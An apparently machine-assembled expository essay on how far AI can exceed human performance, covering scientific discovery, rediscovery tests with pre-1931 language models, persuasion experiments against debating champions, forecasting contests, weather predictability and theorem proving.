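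Automation can shorten the gaps between experiments. *The Socratic PAUSE* describes self-driving laboratories, in which AI chooses the next experiment, robots carry it out and software analyses the results. In 2023 the operators of one such laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported that it had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the measurements and argued that none of the materials was new. The robots had saved a lot of time on mixing and heating powders, but people still had to identify the resulting materials.

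Simulation can replace an experiment when people know the relevant rules and have enough computing power to run the calculation. Engineers test many designs for an aircraft wing on a computer before they build one. Neural networks can sometimes make predictions without explicit rules. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, point out that weather models such as GraphCast often beat traditional simulations although they contain no explicit equations for how air moves.

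These networks depend on past measurements, however. GraphCast was trained on about four decades of weather data, and AlphaFold on roughly 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined over half a century. The networks let people apply those measurements to new cases, but they are less reliable for anything unlike their data, such as an entirely new type of organism.

A simulation can show what a theory implies but not whether the theory is true. Suppose astronomers in 1850 had owned a modern supercomputer and simulated the solar system with Newton's laws. However long the simulation ran, Mercury's simulated orbit would not have shown the extra drift that general relativity later explained. They could have discovered the drift only by comparing the simulation with observations of the real planet.

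### The abstraction barrier

All this assumes that a machine could recognise a new idea if its data called for one. Alexander Lerchner, a member of the group that wrote *From AGI to ASI*, doubts it. His "abstraction barrier" is the hypothesis that systems trained mainly on human writing can't get far beyond human concepts. As Genewein and colleagues present it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

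1. A computer manipulates symbols, but computation alone doesn't connect the symbols with the world.
2. Only an agent with experiences can make that connection.
3. Language models take over the symbols that people have already connected with the world.
4. So they can recombine human concepts but can't discover fundamentally new ones.

The first two steps come from *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), which uses them to argue that AI can simulate consciousness but not have it. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) discusses Lerchner's argument at length and also treats machine consciousness as that argument's main target. Even if Lerchner is right about consciousness, the conclusion about discovery needs the further assumption that forming a new concept requires conscious experience.

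That assumption is doubtful. AlphaZero developed chess ideas that were new to grandmasters, and few people think it experiences anything. Lerchner could reply that its programmers supplied the board, the pieces and the rules. But a camera supplies a machine with numbers in much the same way, and a program may be able to find new patterns in those too.

Logically, a machine isn't limited to human vocabulary either. Mathematicians regularly build new concepts out of old ones, and any concept a program can compute can be defined in an existing programming language. The difficulty is finding the few useful definitions among an astronomical number of useless ones. A system that has learned human concepts will probably search near them first, which helps when a useful definition is nearby but may hold the system back otherwise.

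Genewein and colleagues argue for the barrier with a thought experiment in which a modern model is trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that such a model could reason its way to general relativity without concepts such as calculus and electromagnetism. This is surely right, but no human of that time could have done it either. People needed more than two centuries, along with better telescopes, new mathematics and experiments on electricity. The fair comparison would be with a machine that could also build instruments and invent intermediate concepts.

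Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, makes the narrower claim that language models are good at finding patterns and increasingly good at formal proof, but lack a mechanism for inventing new explanations from few observations. His example is Einstein's realisation that a falling person feels no weight. According to *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026), Zahavy attributes this to Einstein's ability to imagine himself in a falling lift, an ability that a model without a body lacks. But Einstein had presumably never been in a falling lift. He needed to know what falling and weight feel like. People have described both in writing, but it is disputed whether a description is enough.

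### Could an AI rediscover general relativity?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed testing whether a system could come up with relativity from the information Einstein had (*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*). In a more specific version, reported in Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, developers would train a system only on knowledge from before about 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis would count a system that succeeded as AGI. Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025), in *The Einstein Test*, present the same kind of feat as a sign of superintelligence. That label seems too generous, because one human has already done it. But almost nobody else could have, so a system that met Hassabis's standard for AGI would still be far above a typical person.

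A training cutoff of 1906 would be a much better test of whether AI can invent new principles than a cutoff of 1911. In 1907, Einstein published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, and in 1911 he used it to predict that gravity bends light. A system trained on everything up to 1911 could therefore read about the jump that Zahavy considers the hardest part, though it would still have to find the right mathematics, which took Einstein four more years.

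*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formal procedure in which a committee of experts chooses a past breakthrough and the system receives all the knowledge that existed before that breakthrough. The hard part is removing every trace of later knowledge. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) describes a similar test for astronomy that withholds later documents from the system, but acknowledges that a model may already have learned the answers in training.

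*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much this can matter. A language model with 20 billion parameters, or adjustable settings, had to pick which of two explanations reinterpreted the existing theory. The test covered three episodes from the history of science and two invented ones, with and without identifying names.

| Episode | Names given | Names hidden | Names and statistics hidden |
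|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or dust in space | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's aether theory | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two invented episodes | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All episodes | 87% | 48% | 53% |

With the names hidden, the model did well only on relativity, probably because it recognised the formula. On the other four episodes together it was right 35 per cent of the time, while guessing would give 50 per cent. The model is small by current standards, so a stronger one might do better. But these results are a good reason to distrust any "rediscovery" by a model trained on accounts of the original discovery.

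### Models trained only on old text

A model that has never seen later text avoids this problem. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The model should know nothing about digital computers, so they tested whether it could learn to program from a few examples in the prompt.

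With 100 attempts at each problem, the model solved a small share of them, always with a single simple line or a slight change to one of the examples. In one case, given a program that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This suggests that it had some grasp of how to undo an operation, although with 100 attempts it might have made the change by luck. Similar models got slowly better at programming as their size increased.

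Some later knowledge leaked into the model anyway, including facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany, probably through misdated documents or modern introductions to old books. Levine and colleagues mention Hassabis's question about general relativity but did not test it.

Other models have earlier cutoffs. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists several, including its own 7-billion-parameter TypewriterLM and a smaller model with a cutoff of 1900. TypewriterLM needs about 30 per cent more information to encode each character of text from after its cutoff than from before it, which means it predicts the later text less well. The increase is larger for a modern Llama model, at 42 per cent for text written after 2023.

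None of these models could fairly settle Hassabis's question, because they are far weaker than today's best systems. A modern model of the same size couldn't develop general relativity either if the theory were missing from its training data. There may also be too little old text to train a much better model. Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the first ChatGPT, but Llama 3.1 was trained on 15 trillion. Researchers may not be able to run the test properly unless they find a way for models to learn more from less text. Shalyt and colleagues also suggest testing AI in artificial worlds, where developers could create as much data as they liked and no book would contain the answer.

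### Outperforming the people in the data

A system that learns by imitation can be better than everyone it imitates. In *Transcendence*, Edwin Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on chess games by players rated no higher than 1,000. When the model always played the move to which it assigned the highest probability, it reached a rating of about 1,500. Under the Elo formula, a player with that rating should score about 95 per cent against one rated 1,000.

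A model trained on weak players' games can play better than they do because the players make different mistakes. Suppose 40 per cent of them find the best move in a position, and the others split among six bad ones. An average player is right 40 per cent of the time, but a model that always picks the most popular move is right every time. Zhang and colleagues found no such gain when they used games by players rated up to 1,500, apparently because these players' mistakes were less varied. So this method removes errors but doesn't add ideas that none of the players had.

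Language may give a model a similar advantage. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (Lupyan et al., 2026) describes words as compact representations that many minds have shaped over time. A model that learns from text therefore starts with the combined work of millions of people and need not share their individual limits.

Producing ideas that are not in the human record seems to take search as well as imitation. In 2025 DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dated from 1969. A language model proposed changes to a program, an automatic test scored each version, and the best versions became the starting point for further changes. Genewein and colleagues also mention a proposed proof of a well-known conjecture about the power of quantum computers,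 written so that a computer can check it. These examples are strong evidence against a cap on results, at least where a test exists, but weaker evidence against a cap on concepts, because people had already defined the problems and what would count as a solution.

Shalyt and colleagues sort discoveries in physics into new solutions or capabilities, new equations or laws, and new mathematical frameworks, such as calculus or field theory. They give AI examples of the first two but put only a question mark under the third. They also think the field is moving away from new frameworks, because the best-known recent systems predict well without offering any theory. Developers partly chose this direction by rewarding accurate prediction more than explanation. Thousands of human physicists produce perhaps a few new frameworks in a century, so the fact that AI hasn't produced one yet is only weak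 evidence that it can't.

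## How much better than humans each kind of task allows

A careful child can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine, however intelligent, can play it better. On any task, a machine's lead over the best human can't exceed the headroom, which is the gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance.

Draughts leaves only a little room to improve on the best human play. Marion Tinsley, the strongest human player, lost fewer than ten games in about 45 years of serious competition, so his play must have been close to perfect.

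Chess leaves much more room above the best humans. The game is finite, so perfect play exists, but nobody knows what it looks like because chess has roughly 10^44 possible positions, compared with only 5 × 10^20 in draughts. One measure of the human shortfall is the head start the best players need against a program. When a program first beat the world champion in 1997, removing one of its pawns was enough to make the human the favourite, according to Scott Alexander's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* on Astral Codex Ten. The figure is now about 2.4 pawns. The best humans are therefore at least that far from perfect play, and perhaps further, since the programs may still be improving.

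There may be less room to improve on chess programs than on human players. Most experts believe that chess is a draw if both sides play perfectly. If they are right, even a perfect player can only draw against a program that makes no losing mistake.

### When more intelligence stops helping

Economists call the extra output from one more unit of an input its marginal return. This return usually falls as more of the input is added while the other inputs stay the same. An air force with no spare planes, for example, gains little from hiring more pilots.

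Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, applied this idea to intelligence in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wanted people to ask "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?", a passage that the economist Jones quotes at the start of a paper on AI. Amodei listed five things that can hold back even a very intelligent machine, and *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator based on the essay, compares their effects in different fields:

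- The outside world is slow. Cells and animals grow at their own pace.
- The necessary data may not exist. Particle physicists can't choose between some theories without a larger accelerator.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that nobody can predict them much further ahead than people already do.
- People can refuse to cooperate, and laws can forbid an experiment or delay a product.
- The laws of physics set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

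Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around most of these obstacles over time, but not the laws of physics. For instance, a machine might design a cell test to replace a slow animal trial. The obstacles therefore limit how quickly a superintelligence could achieve things more than what it could eventually achieve. He applies the same reasoning to AI that helps build better AI, and expects the effect to be smaller than people might imagine.

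The AI researcher François Chollet thinks intelligence has diminishing returns. In posts quoted by the newsletter Noahpinion, he describes intelligence as a ratio that measures how well a mind converts what it has into results, and says this ratio has an upper bound. He compares increasing it to "making the ball rounder", and says that past some point the ball is already nearly round. He accepts that individual people haven't quite reached the bound.

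People may seem close to perfect at a task only because nobody has seen it done better. The chess champions of the 1980s were the best players anyone had seen, but they were at least two pawns short of perfect play. Whether people are near the limit has to be checked task by task.

### The claim that people are already near the limit

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor named two tasks in which they think people are nearly as good as anything could be. Their argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) runs roughly as follows:

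1. The main weakness of human thinking is its lack of speed, which is why machines dominate chess.
2. Most real work doesn't need very fast calculation. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow tools for the fast parts and stay in charge of the rest.
3. In many other tasks, the remaining errors come from chance, and no amount of skill can remove them.
4. So there are few real tasks in which machines will leave people as far behind as they have in chess.

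Their two examples are forecasting and persuasion. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people worked in teams with simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They allowed some margin for error in both predictions because people have well-known minor weaknesses, such as limited patience.

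This is a useful claim because evidence can count against it, and in 2026 a good deal of evidence arrived.

### AI against debating champions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations. In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics.

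The debaters who served as human persuaders had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours on research, and prizes of up to £1,000 gave them a strong reason to try hard.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinions | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
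| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI shifted opinions by about 13 points, one and a half times as much as the debaters did. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as AI's. The debaters spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This raised their effect by only one point, which could have been chance.

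How large this lead looks depends on the unit. AI was only four points ahead of the coached debaters on a 100-point scale. But persuaders of the same kind differed very little in skill, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so the lead was almost six standard deviations.

Most of the AI's lead came from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested an AI limited to human length and speed, and its effect was within a tenth of a point of the coached debaters' effect.

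The researchers think AI won by fitting in more facts. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed version made about 12. Across the different groups of humans and AI systems, the number of claims predicted the change in opinion very well. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the coached debaters tied with the slowed AI even though their figures imply they made only about five claims each.

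The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false. A machine could therefore be more persuasive than its opponent without knowing or understanding more.

This advantage is also limited by how fast people can read. Six or seven replies of 294 words add up to about 1,900 words, which take nearly eight minutes to read at 250 words a minute, more than half the time a typical conversation lasts. A machine could still choose better arguments or talk to the same person every day, but nobody has measured how much either would add.

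### Donations, and what lasted

In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After each conversation, the participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

People who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average than people in the control group, and people who talked to AI gave 21.3 pence more. AI's effect was more than three times the canvassers', the widest margin in the study. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but AI's lead of 14.7 pence is very unlikely to be due to chance.

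These effects mostly faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, leaving AI ahead by 1.5 points. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to Narayanan and Kapoor, counts their claims about persuasion and forecasting among predictions that have proved false or soon will. This goes too far for persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor had already discussed a test in which people gave up £20 to charity, and objected that people often donate to charity voluntarily. The same objection applies to giving away part of a £1 bonus, and nobody in these experiments had to act against a serious interest of their own.

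The experiments also prevented people from using tools. Participants couldn't paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply. A debater with prepared paragraphs might have closed some of the gap, and one with an AI assistant might have closed all of it.

But the results are evidence against the more general idea that trained people are near the limit of persuasion. They also weaken the second step of the argument, because speed mattered a great deal in an ordinary conversation.

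### Errors that skill can't remove

Forecasting has a clearer ceiling. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a probability *p* and a forecaster gives it a probability *q*, then:

expected score = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

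Suppose the true probability is 60 per cent. The first part of the error is then 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, and even the best forecaster can't avoid it. For someone who says 70 per cent, the second part is 0.1 squared, or 0.01, which brings the total to 0.25. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, trained forecasters have already made the second part small on most political questions, so a better mind could gain very little.

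But *p* depends on what the forecaster knows. After a coin has landed under a cup, the probability of heads is 50 per cent for most people in the room, but someone who has peeked knows the answer. A machine that knew more, or inferred more from the same facts, could reduce the first part too. The main dispute is over how much of that part comes from real chance and how much from ignorance.

People differ in how far ahead they can see. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues of superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. Superforecasters could tell events that would happen from those that wouldn't as well 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

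### The Metaculus Cup and ForecastBench

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. Metaculus is a forecasting website, and the cup had hundreds of entrants. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether any US state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning AI, spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it.

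Humans came third and fourth in the cup, so the margin was narrow. In chess, no human would finish near the best programs if several of them entered a tournament. Hindustan Times notes that the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best and that the cup's forecasts reach only about four months ahead. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies involved, describes such results as closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head tests.

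AI has done less well in the contests Metaculus also runs between bots and its own professional forecasters. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the bots trailed the professionals by 11.3 points on Metaculus' scoring in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The professionals were still ahead in *FutureEval Spring Results*, which covers bots built on models as recent as GPT-5.4. Combining bots into teams helped, but teams got worse once they had more than about ten members.

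ForecastBench is the longest-running comparison of AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If the best system, built by Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a difference at least as large as the one observed would still arise about 41 per cent of the time. The institute said the results fit parity better than outperformance.

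It also acknowledged that its human forecasts date from 2024, so it had to estimate statistically how the same people would have done on later questions. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the people in the 2024 sample worked mostly alone and seldom updated their forecasts. Teams usually do better, and Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was mainly about teams.

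Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the prices on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. In an earlier analysis, forecasts from one model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 forecasters on ForecastBench with those prices and found that 442 did worse and none reliably did better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

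That could mean that market prices are near the limit, or only that neither people nor machines have learned to improve on them yet. Some AI developers have made money by betting against the market. One turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. But this was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and with so many gamblers, somebody was bound to do extremely well by chance.

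AI's strength in forecasting again seems to be speed. *Telling the Future* reports that a model can do in half an hour the research that would take a person a week, and that one agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question. Governments and companies often need answers to conditional questions, such as how a change of government would affect the stock market, but AI does worse on these. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions in a test about a year earlier, and that experts still thought the systems were worse than superforecasters.

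Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held up fairly well so far. AI now forecasts about as well as very good individuals, but not much better. However, the results would look the same if AI were passing the human level on its way to becoming much better.

### Guesses about the forecasting ceiling

Daniel Reeves expects AI to stop improving at forecasting when it is slightly better than humans. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, he compares most predictions to forecasting next month's weather. A 2010 study he co-wrote found that prediction markets beat very simple statistical models by only 3 per cent on sports results and 6 per cent on film revenues.

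Alexander replies that sport is a special case, because leagues use salary caps and similar rules to keep teams evenly matched, since people wouldn't watch a contest whose winner was obvious. In Reeves's sports data, the best forecasts beat a guess of 50 per cent by about 0.04 Brier points. Professional forecasters on Metaculus, who mostly forecast geopolitics, beat it by 0.13.

Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond top humans. He made three rough estimates of the highest score AI could reach on a scale where professional superforecasters score about 35, the best human team scores 40 to 50, and a perfect forecaster scores 100. Each assumes that the best possible AI will improve on the best humans by as much as some earlier advance improved on what came before it.

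| Advance used for comparison | Estimated ceiling | AI's average forecast for events that happen, when the market says 50% |
|---|---|---|
| From simple statistical models to prediction markets | 56 | 54% |
| From ordinary superforecasters to the best team | 65 | 56% |
| From the best human chess players to machines | 85 | 62% |

He describes these figures as napkin maths, and they depend heavily on which advance one picks. They can also understate how much a better forecaster improves on the market. Suppose the market gives 50 per cent to a large number of events, and a better forecaster correctly sorts them into two equal groups, with probabilities of 64 and 36 per cent. Of the events that happen, 64 per cent come from the 64 per cent group, so the forecaster's average forecast for them is 0.64 × 64 + 0.36 × 36, or about 54 per cent. That average is only 4 points above the market's, although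 the forecaster has corrected every question by 14 points. The highest estimate, 62 per cent, corresponds to corrections of almost 25 points.

### When errors double every two days

The weather shows how a ceiling can arise even when people know the laws very well. The atmosphere is chaotic, which means that small errors in measuring its present state grow exponentially. If errors double every two days, a gain in precision buys this much extra time:

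extra days = 2 × log₂(gain in precision)

Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days, and the forecast is useless once its temperatures are wrong by more than about 6.4 degrees. An initial error of 0.1 degrees reaches that size after six doublings, or 12 days. If the first measurement is a thousand times more precise, the initial error is 0.0001 degrees and reaches that size after about 16 doublings, or 32 days. Each thousandfold gain in precision therefore adds about 20 days. A forecast for the same day next year would need an initial error more than 10^50 times smaller than 0.1 degrees.

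This precision requires instruments, not just better thinking. Placing instruments a thousand times closer together in all three dimensions would take a billion times as many.

The real atmosphere is probably harder to predict than this example. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow much faster than errors in large ones and spread to them. If so, each improvement in precision would extend forecasts by less than the last. If the first tenfold improvement added five days and each later one added half as much as the one before, the total gain could never exceed ten days. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that a tenfold reduction in present errors would extend useful forecasts of daily weather by up to five days. The limit is about 15 days, according to Hindustan Times.

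In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim used GraphCast, DeepMind's AI weather model, to look for starting conditions that would have produced better forecasts for 2020. Slightly adjusting the starting conditions cut the average error at ten days by 86 per cent, and the forecasts stayed useful for more than 30 days.

Vonich and Hakim needed to know the later weather to find the adjustments, so this doesn't give anyone a 30-day forecast. Some of the adjustments may also have compensated for GraphCast's faults. When the researchers put the adjusted starting conditions into a different AI model, the error fell by at most 21 per cent.

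In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig found that an AI weather model failed to reproduce the very rapid growth of tiny errors seen in physical simulations. Such a model would make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. Two weeks is therefore still the best-supported estimate of how far ahead daily weather can be predicted, though it is less certain than it was.

Limits on prediction don't always limit what a machine can achieve. A superintelligence that couldn't predict where a storm would strike next month could still reduce the damage by designing stronger roofs.

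### Mathematics has no noise

Mathematics is among the tasks that leave the most room to outperform humans, because it requires no measurements of the world and chance doesn't affect whether a proof is correct. Some statements can't be proved from a given set of axioms, but people are nowhere near running out of those that can.

New ideas can also save an unlimited amount of work. In 1987 the philosopher George Boolos published a short, valid argument whose full proof in the standard system of logic would need vastly more symbols than there are atoms in the universe. In a slightly stronger system, the proof takes about a page. A mind that found better concepts could therefore prove things that a faster mind with the old ones never would.

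Machines have begun to use some of this room for improvement over humans. Genewein and colleagues list a proof by OpenAI that the equations of fluid flow can break down in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. It is too early to say how many new theorems OpenAI's 722 manuscripts contain. Even where the proof checker Lean has verified a proof, someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper.

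Even with that uncertainty, no individual mathematician could write nearly as much in the same time. The release is weaker evidence that machines have better ideas than the best mathematicians, because a large batch of results can come from speed and from trying many problems at once.

The table compares the tasks in this section. Only the first two ceilings are known exactly.

| Task | Best humans | Best machines | Ceiling | What sets the ceiling |
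|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | Perfect | Perfect | A draw against perfect play | The rules |
| Draughts | Very rare losses | Perfect | A draw against perfect play | The rules |
| Chess | Need a head start of about 2.4 pawns against machines | Far above any human | Unknown, probably a draw against perfect play | The rules |
| Changing opinions in one text conversation | 9.7 points | About 13 points | Unknown | Reading speed and willingness to change one's mind |
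| Raising donations from a £1 bonus | 6.6 pence above the control group | 21.3 pence above the control group | Less than £1 | What people are willing to give |
| Forecasting world events a few months ahead | Roughly equal to the best machines | Roughly equal to the best humans | Unknown, with guesses from slightly to far above both | Chance and missing information |
| Forecasting daily weather | About 10 days, using physical simulations | About 10 days | About 15 days, disputed | Growth of small errors |
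| Proving theorems | Most of known mathematics | Hundreds of new results, partly verified | None in sight | Axioms, length of proofs and computing power |
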